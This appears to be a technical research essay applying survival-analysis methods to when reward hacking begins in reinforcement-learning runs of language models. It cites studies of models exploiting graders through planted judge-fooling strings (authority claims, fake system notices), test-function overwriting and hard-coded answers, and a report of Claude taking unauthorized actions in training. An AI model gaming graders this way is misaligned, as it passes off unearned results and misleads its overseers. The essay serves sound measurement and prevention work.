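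Two more invented recipes, C and D, have ten runs each. Under recipe C, four runs hacked at steps 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the other six had not hacked by step 300. Under recipe D, eight runs hacked, one every ten steps from step 210 to step 280. The recipes clearly behave differently, but the log-rank test gives a p-value of 0.29 because C's early excess of onsets partly cancels its later deficit. The Cox model estimates C's hazard at about half of D's, although every onset in the first 200 steps was in C.

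Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, propose comparing restricted means when the hazards may not be proportional. The restricted mean to step 300 is 198 clean steps for C and 256 for D, so D gives 58 more clean steps on average over a 300-step run. The difference is the signed area between the two curves, and *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes that it can change sign if the curves cross. If the remaining clean runs stayed clean, C would have the higher restricted mean at any horizon beyond step 445. The team therefore has to choose the horizon before seeing the curves. For A and B, the difference is 62 steps with a standard error of 36, so this comparison is also inconclusive.

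An accelerated-failure model describes a recipe as stretching or shrinking the time to onset:

ln T = μ + γx + σε,

where T is the onset step, ε is random variation and e^γ is the factor by which B multiplies every onset step. A censored run contributes the probability that its onset is later than its last step. The model suits claims such as the one by Deng and colleagues that their selected orderings delayed hacking by 96.6%, which is a factor of 1.97.

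The ratio of onset steps and the hazard ratio coincide only in special cases. Under a Weibull distribution, where the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), a recipe that multiplies onset steps by r has a hazard ratio of r^(−k). Delaying onset by a factor of 1.97 therefore gives a hazard ratio of 0.51 if the hazard is constant (k = 1) and 0.26 if it rises in proportion to the step (k = 2). A reader who sees a hazard ratio of 0.26 in one study and "twice as late" in another might wrongly conclude that the first recipe works better.

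Splitting the run into periods, each with its own hazard ratio, can also mislead, because a recipe can keep an early benefit after its hazard ratio returns to 1. Suppose 80% of A's runs are clean at step 100 and 40% at step 300, and a change to the recipe halves the hazard for the first 100 steps only. With the change, 89% of runs are clean at step 100 and 45% at step 300, so the changed recipe stays ahead even though the ratio after step 100 is 1. Beyersmann and colleagues make the same point about medical treatments.

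### What a few runs can show

The power to detect a difference between recipes depends more on the number of onsets than on the number of runs. For two recipes with equally many runs, an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio at the 5% level takes about 31/(ln HR)² onsets. Detecting a halved hazard takes about 65. If 60% of runs hack within the budget under the old recipe and the new recipe halves the hazard, getting that many onsets takes about 135 runs. At 49 GPU-hours each, the average for Deng and colleagues' larger model, those runs would use nearly three quarters as many GPU-hours as all 325 runs in their collection. Detecting a hazard ratio of 0.26 takes only about 17 onsets, so ten seeds per recipe are enough to detect large effects but not moderate ones.

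With very few runs, the usual approximations fail, and an exact test is safer. It counts how many ways of assigning the runs to the recipes would give a result at least as extreme. With three runs per recipe, there are 20 possible assignments, so even a perfect split has a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per recipe, the minimum falls to 2/70, or 0.03. Lyu and colleagues had a perfect split in one three-against-three comparison, where all three runs whose starting model had learned some exploit strings hacked and none of the three matched runs without those strings did.

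These calculations assume independent runs. Seeds of one recipe are independent if the question concerns only that starting checkpoint and prompt order. They are not independent if the question extends to other checkpoints or orders the team might have used, because anything unusual about a checkpoint affects every run that starts from it. If the onsets of runs from the same checkpoint have a correlation of 0.5, twelve runs from three checkpoints estimate the average onset about as precisely as five independent runs would.

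The same problem affects Deng and colleagues' comparison of prompt orderings. They report that exploitation consistently started later under the four selected orderings than under the four ordinary ones. If it started later under every selected ordering than under every ordinary one, the exact p-value is 0.03, regardless of how many seeds each ordering had.

Comparing the recipes within each checkpoint keeps differences between checkpoints from affecting the result. For the log-rank test, the team calculates E and the variance separately for each checkpoint, then sums each across checkpoints. Only training from new checkpoints can show whether the result would hold for them.

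### Several loopholes in one run

If a grader has several loopholes, the first exploit to become dominant can stop the others from spreading. Suppose recipe A's runs with onsets at steps 60, 120 and 210 exploited loophole X, and those with onsets at steps 90, 150 and 260 exploited loophole Y.

The cause-specific hazard of X is the chance that X has its onset at a step, given that neither loophole has had one before. Its estimate at step k is xₖ/nₖ, where xₖ counts the onsets through X and nₖ the runs still without any onset. The cumulative incidence of X is the share of runs in which X came first, by step t. The Aalen–Johansen estimator calculates it as

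F(t) = Σ (k ≤ t) S(k−1) · xₖ/nₖ,

where S is the Kaplan–Meier curve for onsets of either kind. For X, the sum at step 300 is 1 · 1/10 + 0.8 · 1/8 + 0.6 · 1/6, or 30%.

A common mistake is to treat each run that exploited loophole Y first as censored, draw a Kaplan–Meier curve for loophole X alone, and report one minus that curve as the share of runs that exploit X.

| Estimate at step 300 | Loophole X | Loophole Y | Sum |
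|---|---|---|---|
| Aalen–Johansen | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier | 34% | 39% | 73% |

Only 60% of the runs hacked, so the second row cannot be right. Censoring a run at Y's onset assumes that X could still be the run's first exploit, at the same rate as in runs that are still clean. The error grows as more runs hack. If all ten runs had hacked and the last had done so through Y, one minus Kaplan–Meier would give Y a share of 100%. In a medical example, *Competing Risks and Their Impact on Treatment Efficacy Assessment* (2025) studied 73 patients treated for brain tumours, some of whom died before the tumour could return. Censoring the deaths overestimated local treatment failures at 24 months by 9%.

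Censoring at a competing event is still correct for estimating the cause-specific hazard. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* reports the objection that this ignores that patients who have had the competing event can never have the main one. Beyersmann and colleagues reply that the hazard is defined only among those who have had no event, so leaving out the others does not affect it. It is a mistake to turn this hazard alone into a probability, because X's share depends on both hazards.

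*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that people have interpreted one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate as the probability of an event in an ideal world without competing events. For a grader, that means a world in which Y has been patched. This interpretation is valid only if removing Y leaves the hazard of X unchanged, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (2024) points out that this independence cannot be tested from the observed data. Unlike a hospital, which cannot remove the other causes of death, a training team can check whether the hazard of X changes by patching Y and repeating the run.

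### Two models for two questions

Suppose X has a constant hazard of 0.002 per step and Y has 0.004. By step 300, X has taken over in 28% of runs and Y in 56%. The team then rewrites the judge's instructions, which lowers Y's hazard to 0.001 and leaves X's unchanged. By step 300, X now takes over in 40% of runs and Y in 20%.

A cause-specific Cox model for X would give a hazard ratio of 1, because the new instructions made the model no more likely to turn to X at any step where it was still clean. The Fine–Gray model, from 1999, would give a ratio above 1, because X ends up dominating more runs. It works with the subdistribution hazard,

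λ(t) = −d ln(1 − F(t))/dt,

which is the rate of onsets through X among all runs that X has not taken over, including those that Y has. As *Statistical models versus machine learning for competing risks* explains, runs that Y has taken over stay in the risk set here, while the cause-specific model removes them.

Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, say that many people find the Fine–Gray risk set unnatural, since runs that have had a competing event can no longer be exploited first through X. They relate the subdistribution hazard to the cause-specific hazard by a reduction factor, the proportion of the Fine–Gray risk set that has not had a competing event. At step 300 the factor for X is 0.23 under the old instructions and 0.67 under the new ones. The ratio of the subdistribution hazards, new to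 old, thus rises from 1 at the start to 2.9 at step 300. A Fine–Gray model that assumes a constant ratio would report some average of these values.

*Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* (2026) recommends the cause-specific model for questions about causes. An example is whether a longer prompt makes a model more inclined to flatter the judge. The cumulative incidence and the Fine–Gray model suit a team that wants to know how many of its runs will eventually exploit X. A team that reported only the Fine–Gray ratio here might think its new instructions had made X more tempting.

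### Which loophole comes first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the winner of such a race is predictable before training. They chose 14 kinds of string that language-model judges sometimes accept as a correct answer, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a claim of authority that the answer is right. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model they trained, almost never wrote such strings on its own (19 of 174,760 responses), so they added the strings in a short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and the team rotated these rates across three checkpoints so that every string had each rate once.

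From these checkpoints they trained 33 runs with GRPO for 300 steps each. The 24 core runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three checkpoints. The other nine tested three more judges on hard problems. Three control runs started from a checkpoint without planted strings, for a total of 36 runs and seven judges. Each step sampled 256 outputs, and the judge's verdict was the only reward.

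The predictor was the exposure score from the threshold comparison above, scaled to one training step:

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

Propensity is how often the starting model writes the string, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

Twelve of the 36 runs had an onset (a rise of 0.05 held for two evaluations), all on hard problems. The string with the highest exposure came first in all twelve. The string that the judge accepted most often came first in six, and the one that the model wrote most often came first in two. In five runs, the string that came first was neither the most often accepted nor the most often written, so both factors matter.

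Lyu and colleagues also fitted a cause-specific Cox model to the 33 runs with planted strings, censoring each string when another string's onset came first. The hazard ratio was 10.5 (interval 5.1 to 58.8) per unit of log exposure. One unit is a 2.7-fold increase in exposure, so doubling the exposure multiplies the hazard by about 5. The interval is wide because there were only 12 first onsets.

Among those 12 onsets, the slope of log onset step on log exposure was −1.03, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the onset step. This would happen if a takeover needed a fixed number of rewarded exploits, but the number ranged from 234 to 804. The slope is also compatible with the hazard ratio of 10.5. Under a Weibull distribution with a slope of −1, that ratio implies a shape parameter of k = ln 10.5, or 2.35, so a string's hazard rises as the run goes on. This makes sense if each rewarded exploit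 makes the next more likely.

The fitted line leaves out the runs without an onset. It predicts an onset at step 144 for an exposure of 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any string had an onset in the main runs, and at step 281 for an exposure of 1. Runs limited to 300 steps would therefore show only the earlier onsets at low exposures, which would tend to make the line too flat. An accelerated failure time model that included the runs without an onset as censored data would avoid this.

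The predictions the team recorded before ten further runs are stronger evidence. Six of those runs started from new checkpoints, each fine-tuned with only two planted strings, which appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The team chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners.

| Planted strings (predicted winner first) | Exposures | Predicted onset (90% window) | First onset | Onset of the other string |
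|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority, claim of proof | 3.33, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 | none |
| The same pair | 3.37, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 | 70 |
| "{", "Thought process:" | 4.33, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 | 50 |
| The same pair | 4.55, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 | 170 |
| Claim of proof, fake system notice | 3.23, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 | none |
| The same pair | 3.66, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 | none |

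The predicted string won all six times. The timing predictions were weaker, since the upper end of each window is about 3.5 times the lower end. All six onsets also came earlier than the central prediction. If early and late errors were equally likely, all six would fall on the same side only 3% of the time. The timing formula probably needs adjusting for each new set of checkpoints.

The evidence that exposure identifies the winner better than propensity alone is only suggestive when counted by checkpoint. Over the 18 runs with an onset from the main experiment and these six, exposure identified the winner in 12 more runs than propensity alone (p = 0.0005) and in 10 more than the false-positive rate alone (p = 0.002). Those runs started from nine checkpoints. Exposure identified the winner for all nine, compared with four for propensity alone (p = 0.063 for the difference) and two for the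 false-positive rate alone (p = 0.016).

Exposure also doesn't explain why easy problems prevented exploitation. Some strings had exposures up to 9.4 on easy problems but never became common. The judges accepted about a fifth of early outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit on a hard problem received about 2.6 times as much advantage as one on an easy problem. However, the hard and easy problems also came from different sources.

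Lyu and colleagues cite CATCH (2026), a testbed of coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, as showing that a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges. Deng and colleagues suggest a similar reason why hacking starts earlier when prompts are ordered from easy to hard: correct programs are rarer on the late, hard prompts, so they compete less with exploits. Their finding that a starting model's hacking rate poorly predicts when hacking starts does not contradict the result on exposure, which compares strings within one run, where all strings share the same starting model, judge and problems.

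### When one takeover changes the next

The Cox model above censors every other string when the first one takes over. This is valid for estimating each string's hazard of taking over first, but the later onsets show that the remaining strings' hazards change after the first takeover.

In three of the six runs with two planted strings, the other string had its own onset later and had replaced the winner by step 300. The timing formula predicts these later onsets at about steps 317, 191 and 225, but they came at steps 70, 50 and 170. Even allowing for the early onsets in all six runs, at least the first two came much sooner than the string's own exposure would suggest.

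A possible explanation is that under GRPO, a string spreads when the judge accepts it more often than the other outputs in its group. At the start of these runs, the judges accepted 21% to 22% of outputs, so both strings could spread, and exposure determined which took over first. Once the claim of authority filled most groups, average acceptance approached that string's rate of 61%. The claim of proof, accepted 90% of the time, could still spread, but any string accepted less than 61% of the time would become rarer. In all six runs in the study with a later onset, the later string had the higher false-positive rate. A first takeover can therefore raise the hazard of one loophole and nearly eliminate that of another.

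The second string also has to keep appearing in the outputs after the other string takes over. In one of the runs with the claim of authority, the claim of proof had disappeared from the outputs, and the string that had taken over stayed dominant.

Deng and colleagues describe a similar reversal in their environment where a program can pass by getting only the printed examples right. Faulty attempts that passed only these examples were fairly common at first and programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs eventually dominated.

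Lyu and colleagues repeated four core runs with a rule blocking one string, to find out what happens without the winning loophole. Blocking the string with the highest false-positive rate left the winner unchanged in two runs. Blocking the winner in the other two delayed the first onset by only 10 and 20 steps, because another string took over. Exposure predicted the replacement in one of these runs, but in the other the predicted string stayed flat and the third-ranked one took over. The judge accepted the predicted string on 30% of problems, barely more often than the model's ordinary outputs (26%), so using it gave almost no advantage.

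This led them to a score that subtracts the starting acceptance rate q₀ from the false-positive rate:

propensity × (false-positive rate − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)).

In the core runs, it separates exploited from unexploited strings slightly better than exposure does (0.993 compared with 0.974, where 1 is perfect). In the case where the prediction failed, it ranked the eventual winner second, so it would have missed that case too.

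### Runs stopped because of how they behaved

A stopping rule can depend on results and still satisfy the earlier assumption that runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to how close they were to an onset. Beyersmann and colleagues show that a study can stop following all patients after a planned number of events, because one patient's hazard is not changed by other patients' events. A team could likewise launch 20 seeds and stop all of them at the tenth onset.

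Stopping one run because of its own behaviour is different, and developers have good reasons to do it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. The company also says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Runs affected by such decisions are unlikely to have the same risk as the runs that continue.

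Suppose each of recipe A's six hacking runs looks suspicious 20 steps before its onset, and the developer halts three of them then, at steps 70, 130 and 190. If the developer treats these as ordinary censored runs, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that hack by step 300 falls from 60% to 37%, and the restricted mean rises from 209 to 249 steps. In the extreme case, if the developer halted every run at an exploit rate of 2%, no run would reach the 50% rate that marks onset.

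The simplest remedy is to put bounds on the share. It is 30% if none of the three halted runs would have hacked by step 300, and 60% if all of them would have. This interval requires no assumptions about the halted runs, but it becomes too wide to be useful when the developer halts many of them.

Another approach gives more weight to the runs that continued despite looking equally suspicious. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* sets out the steps. The analyst fits a regression that predicts the chance p of being halted at each evaluation, from what the developer could see at the time. A run that continues gets the weight

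W = Π 1/(1 − p),

multiplied over its evaluations so far. In the example, a suspicious run has a chance of one half of being halted, so each one that continues counts double from that point. The estimated share that hack becomes 58%, close to the true 60%.

The method worked there because the invented developer halted suspicious runs at random. The method needs data on everything that predicts both halting and hacking, as *Two-stage estimation to adjust for treatment switching in randomised trials* stresses. If the developer halted a run after reading a worrying transcript but recorded only the exploit rate, the weights will be wrong. The method also needs some suspicious runs to continue. If the developer halts 95% of them, each one that continues counts as 20 runs, and if it halts all of them, there are none left to weight. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using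 Observational Data* lists extreme weights among the main dangers, and with ten seeds a single run could determine the result.

Collapse should instead be counted as a competing event. This gives the share of runs that hacked without collapsing first, and it requires no guess about what a collapsed model would have done. But it can make a bad recipe look better than it is, because fewer runs remain to hack when more collapse early. The team therefore has to report the cumulative incidence of collapse as well.

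Patching a loophole during a run changes the recipe from that step on. The team can end the run's record for the old recipe there and report the patch as a competing event. This gives the share of runs that hacked before anyone intervened, which depends on how quickly the team patches, but not the share that would have hacked without the patch. Exploit rates from after the patch cannot be used to estimate that second share, because the patch affects them.

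The cleanest solution is to save a checkpoint before each intervention and continue training an untouched copy in isolation. This lets the team observe the onset that the intervention would have hidden, but it requires running the remaining training steps on the copy. If the model is capable, the developer may have stopped the run to avoid the risk of training a suspected exploiter further. In that case, the team can count the halt as an event and report the time to "onset or suspicion". The data can support this measure, but it depends on how easily the developer becomes suspicious.

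## Telling never from not yet

Four of recipe A's ten runs had not exploited the grader by step 300. With more training, each of them might have started to exploit it, or might have kept producing honest solutions indefinitely. A developer who plans to train for longer needs to know which.

The case for "not yet" is that a language model gives almost every possible output some probability, so with enough samples it will eventually write an exploit, and the grader will reward it. Ordinary survival models such as the Weibull assume this, because their curve S(t) falls to zero if training continues for long enough. But training can also remove the opportunity, which is the case for "never". An exploit has no advantage in a group where every other output is a correct solution, and a model that solves nearly all of its problems produces mostly such groups.

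In practice, "never" can only mean that the hazard has become negligible. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) recommend interpreting "cured" in the same way, as describing a patient whose risk has become negligible after long enough follow-up.

### A share of runs that never exploit

The mixture cure model, which dates from cancer research around 1950, adds such a group to the survival curve:

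S(t) = c + (1 − c) · S₀(t).

Here c is the share of runs that never exploit the grader, and S₀(t) is the share of the remaining, susceptible runs that are still clean after step t. As t grows, S₀(t) falls to zero and the curve for all runs levels off at c. The model estimates c, but it cannot identify which of the four clean runs will never exploit the grader.

Data up to step 300 are compatible with many values of c. Recipe A's curve ends at 40%, and for any c from 0 to 40%, setting S₀(t) = (S(t) − c)/(1 − c) reproduces the observed curve exactly.

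| Share that never exploits (c) | Susceptible runs still clean at step 300 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 40% | 0% |

Only onsets after step 300 could distinguish these rows. The end of the curve is a reliable estimate of c only if the budget is long enough for the susceptible runs to start exploiting. With a shorter budget, runs that would exploit later count as runs that never exploit, so the estimate of c is often too high (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026, *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*).

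Assuming a shape for S₀ gives a single answer, but that answer depends on the shape assumed. The next table shows three models fitted to recipe A's ten runs by maximum likelihood.

| Model | Estimated c | Probability of the data, relative to the best fit | Predicted share clean at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, c free | 0% | 37% | 18% |
| Weibull, c fixed at 0 | 0% | 70% | 6% |
| Weibull, c free | 37% | 100% | 37% |

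The last two models fit about equally well up to step 300 but disagree completely after it. Freeing c in the Weibull model raises twice the log-likelihood by 0.7, less than the Akaike information criterion's 2-point penalty for an extra parameter. The criterion therefore favours the ordinary Weibull, but ten runs are far too few to reject the cure model.

Formal tests of follow-up confirm that there is too little data. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe one that measures the period without events after the last event, then counts the events in an equally long period ending with that event. Many events followed by none suggest that no susceptible subjects remain. In their example, a leukaemia trial with 261 patients, 19 events fell in the 2.7 years up to the last one, and none in the 2.7 years after it. The test requires at least 10 events in the earlier period. Recipe A had its last onset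 at step 260 and stayed clean for the next 40 steps, but the 40 steps ending at step 260 contain only one onset. Ten seeds can never pass the test, because at least one must stay clean, which leaves at most nine onsets.

Strictly, follow-up is sufficient only if every susceptible run would have its onset within the budget, and no finite budget achieves this under a Weibull distribution. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) therefore proposes a notion of "practically" sufficient follow-up. Silva-Resende and colleagues calculate the time until only a chosen small share of the susceptible group remains event-free. For a share of 1%, this is about step 360 under the cure fit above and about step 820 with c fixed at 0. The required length therefore depends on c, which the longer runs are meant to reveal.

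A plateau can also arise when every run faces the same risk. If each run starts with a hazard of 0.003 per step, and that hazard halves every 230 steps, 37% of runs never exploit the grader. A falling learning rate, such as the one Deng and colleagues use, could produce this pattern. A run may then look settled only because the optimiser is barely changing the weights.

The direct way to choose between the fits is to continue the four clean runs from step 300 to step 600. Under the ordinary Weibull, each run has a 15% chance of staying clean, so the chance that all four do is less than 0.1%. Under the cure model, that chance is 73%. Continuing all four takes 1,200 more steps, the same as four new 300-step runs, but the new runs would provide no data on what happens after step 300.

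### Extending runs from 400 to 800 steps

Wong and colleagues did this experiment in their coding environment, where the model can replace the function that tests its program. On the standard problems, the model hacked within 400 steps in all ten runs without a monitor, but on the easier set it did so in only six of ten. To find out whether the easier problems had prevented hacking in the other four runs or only delayed it, they continued the runs on the easier set to step 800.

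The hacking rate and the share of correct programs on the test problems were nearly the same at step 800 as at step 400, for each seed and on average, and no difference was statistically significant. The four clean runs therefore appear to have stayed clean.

This is fairly good evidence that the hazard had fallen. If it had stayed constant, each run would have had a 40% chance of getting through another 400 steps without hacking. The chance of all four clean runs doing so would have been 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, and a rising hazard would make it even lower. For this model, loophole and set of problems, the 60% hacking rate probably reflects the recipe rather than the 400-step budget.

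It is much weaker evidence that the remaining risk is small. With no onsets in four runs, the chance that a run clean at step 400 hacks by step 800 could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

The model also saw little that was new in the added steps. It had already been through the training problems more than six times by step 400, and it went through them another six times by step 800. Moving a clean run on to harder problems would be a different test, because correct answers would be rarer and an exploit would have a larger advantage. Wong and colleagues lacked the budget to extend their other runs, so it is unknown whether clean runs in their medical and biography environments, or runs with a monitor, are equally stable.

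Late onsets do occur elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found hacking in six main runs. They would have recorded two of these as clean if they had stopped training at 400 steps, and three if they had stopped at 300.

### What ten clean runs can rule out

Now suppose that a recipe produces no onsets at all in ten runs of 300 steps. If p is the chance that a run has an onset within 300 steps, all ten stay clean with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

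p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If a recipe leads to grader exploitation in a quarter of its runs, ten runs will still all be clean 5.6% of the time. Lowering the upper limit on the exploitation rate to 5% takes 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. For the 12 clean runs of Lyu and colleagues on easy problems, the limit is 22%, which applies to the average rate across the judges and starting checkpoints they used.

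A limit on the hazard requires a further assumption. If the hazard h is the same at every step, the ten runs provide 3,000 clean steps, which have a probability of e^(−3000h). Setting this to 5% gives

h = 3.0/3000 ≈ 0.001 per step.

If the hazard is constant, only the total number of steps matters, so five runs of 600 steps, or one of 3,000, would give the same limit. Extending the calculation to step 600 implies that at most 45% of runs would have an onset by then, but none of the ten runs was observed after step 300, so this extrapolation depends entirely on the assumption of a constant hazard.

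The hazard probably rises, at least at first, because each rewarded exploit makes the next more likely. If the Weibull shape is 2.35, as the results of Lyu and colleagues suggest, a recipe whose chance of exploiting by step 300 is at the 26% limit would have a 78% chance of exploiting by step 600.

The true figure could be higher than even 78%, because the hazard could be zero for 300 steps and then jump. This could happen if the most hackable problems come last in the prompt order, or if the model can't write the exploit until step 350. Ten runs of 300 steps would still all be clean. The 26% limit needs no assumption about the hazard, but it covers only onsets up to step 300.

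### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

Since the absence of exploits so far is such weak evidence about later steps, another approach is to measure how close the model is to exploiting the grader. An exploit count of zero can't measure this, so EleutherAI tried to estimate very small exploit probabilities by making exploits artificially common and then correcting for that.

The method uses prefills, which are opening words that the researchers put into the model's reasoning before letting it continue. An opening that hints at cheating leads to far more exploits than the model would produce by itself. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each exploit by how natural its opening was. If the openings y₁ to y_m come from a second model, the estimated exploit probability is

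(1/m) · Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where Eᵢ is 1 if the completion is an exploit and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the opening under the model being studied, and q is its probability under the second model. Suppose that 13% of completions are exploits and that every opening is 10,000 times less likely under the studied model. The estimate is 0.13/10,000, or about 1 in 77,000, and a few hundred samples would be enough to obtain it.

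A good opening has to be natural to the studied model and effective at eliciting exploits. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then had this copy, the donor, write reasoning and used its first words as prefills. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 0.5% of the time and were much less natural to the studied model.

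EleutherAI studied GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on coding problems whose checkers had known flaws. The problem statements hinted at these flaws. EleutherAI taught the model to exploit one set of flaws and measured how it exploited others. To get a true exploit rate for comparison, they sampled up to 64 unprompted solutions per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Estimate divided by measurement |
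|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 0.0017 |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 0.003 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.18 |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 3.9 |

While exploits were rare, the estimates were from hundreds of times to 100,000 times too low, and they became roughly right only when ordinary sampling would have been enough. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, they fell a thousandfold while the true rate rose by half. The estimate of 140%, which is impossible for a probability, shows how noisy the weights are.

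The formula is unbiased in theory, but a few very natural openings can account for most of the true probability, and a small sample usually misses them. EleutherAI's prefills all began with an intention to cheat, so they missed exploits that looked like accidents, which were more common early in training. Of the 56 unprompted exploits at checkpoint 15, 62.5% followed reasoning with no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17% of the 192 at checkpoint 44.

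For four kinds of exploit that appeared late, the estimated rate at checkpoint 25 was 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%. The estimates for earlier checkpoints cannot be checked, because unprompted sampling found no exploits there. Finding none in 64 attempts at each of 62 problems only shows that the true rate is probably below about 0.08%.

### Whether the estimates forecast exploitation

The trend in the estimates predicted later exploitation better than their level did. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit that passed 10% has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the donor's openings,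 the AUC was 0.90 at the first cut-off and 1.00 at the second, compared with 0.27 and 0.52 with Claude's.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because only two of the 16 cases came from the exploit-trained model and stayed below 10%. The exploit took off in six cases, and the other eight came from models that EleutherAI had not trained on exploits. Separating the cases by slope therefore mainly meant separating two kinds of training data.

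The experiment also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning allowed many more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. GPT-OSS also had compatibility problems with the team's reinforcement-learning software. In earlier work with Qwen 3 models, EleutherAI found that reinforcement learning taught hacking very slowly, if at all. In its published example run, the gap between the flawed and the secure checker's rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Fine-tuning on exploits raises their probability from the first step. Reinforcement learning doesn't directly reinforce an exploit until the model samples one, so the probability may show no trend until shortly before onset.

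### Near an onset or far from one

If accurate estimates of the exploit probability were available, they could distinguish between clean runs that look identical. Suppose two runs have produced no exploits in their last 100 steps, with 256 outputs per step. The table below assumes that the exploit probability stays constant, and every row is compatible with that record.

| Exploit probability per output | Average wait for the first exploit | Chance of an exploit in the next 300 steps |
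|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 steps | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 390 steps | 54% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,900 steps | 7% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.9 million steps | 0.008% |

A run in the first row will very soon produce an exploit that training can reinforce, and a run in the last row will almost certainly reach the end of any realistic budget without producing one. But a first exploit does not by itself mark an onset, because it may not spread. One of Lyu and colleagues' control runs, which started from a model with no planted exploit strings, produced 5 such strings in 76,800 outputs, and none of them spread.

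EleutherAI's errors are large enough to move a run from the top of this table to the bottom. At checkpoint 1, the estimate implies a wait of 1.3 million steps, while the measured rate implies 13 steps. The early estimates were all too low, so a high estimate is a reason to expect exploits soon, but a low one is not evidence of safety. A steady rise over many checkpoints would also be a warning, since a constant error does not affect the slope. But the errors varied widely in size between neighbouring checkpoints, so two or three estimates are not enough to establish a trend.

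Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over prompts instead of training steps. They measure the probability p that each test prompt produces a behaviour, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the ten highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly along a straight line, which they extend to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten. A team could use this method to estimate how exploitable its worst remaining training problem is. But the forecast is for a fixed model, and it requires the remaining problems to resemble those tested, which they won't if the team orders problems from easy to hard.

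EleutherAI leaves open whether the trend still predicts exploitation when hacking and clean runs come from the same training data. Wong and colleagues' ten runs on easy problems would be a suitable test, since all ten used the same recipe and six hacked while four stayed clean for 800 steps. Their model answers without reasoning, so the prefills would have to be the opening lines of its programs.
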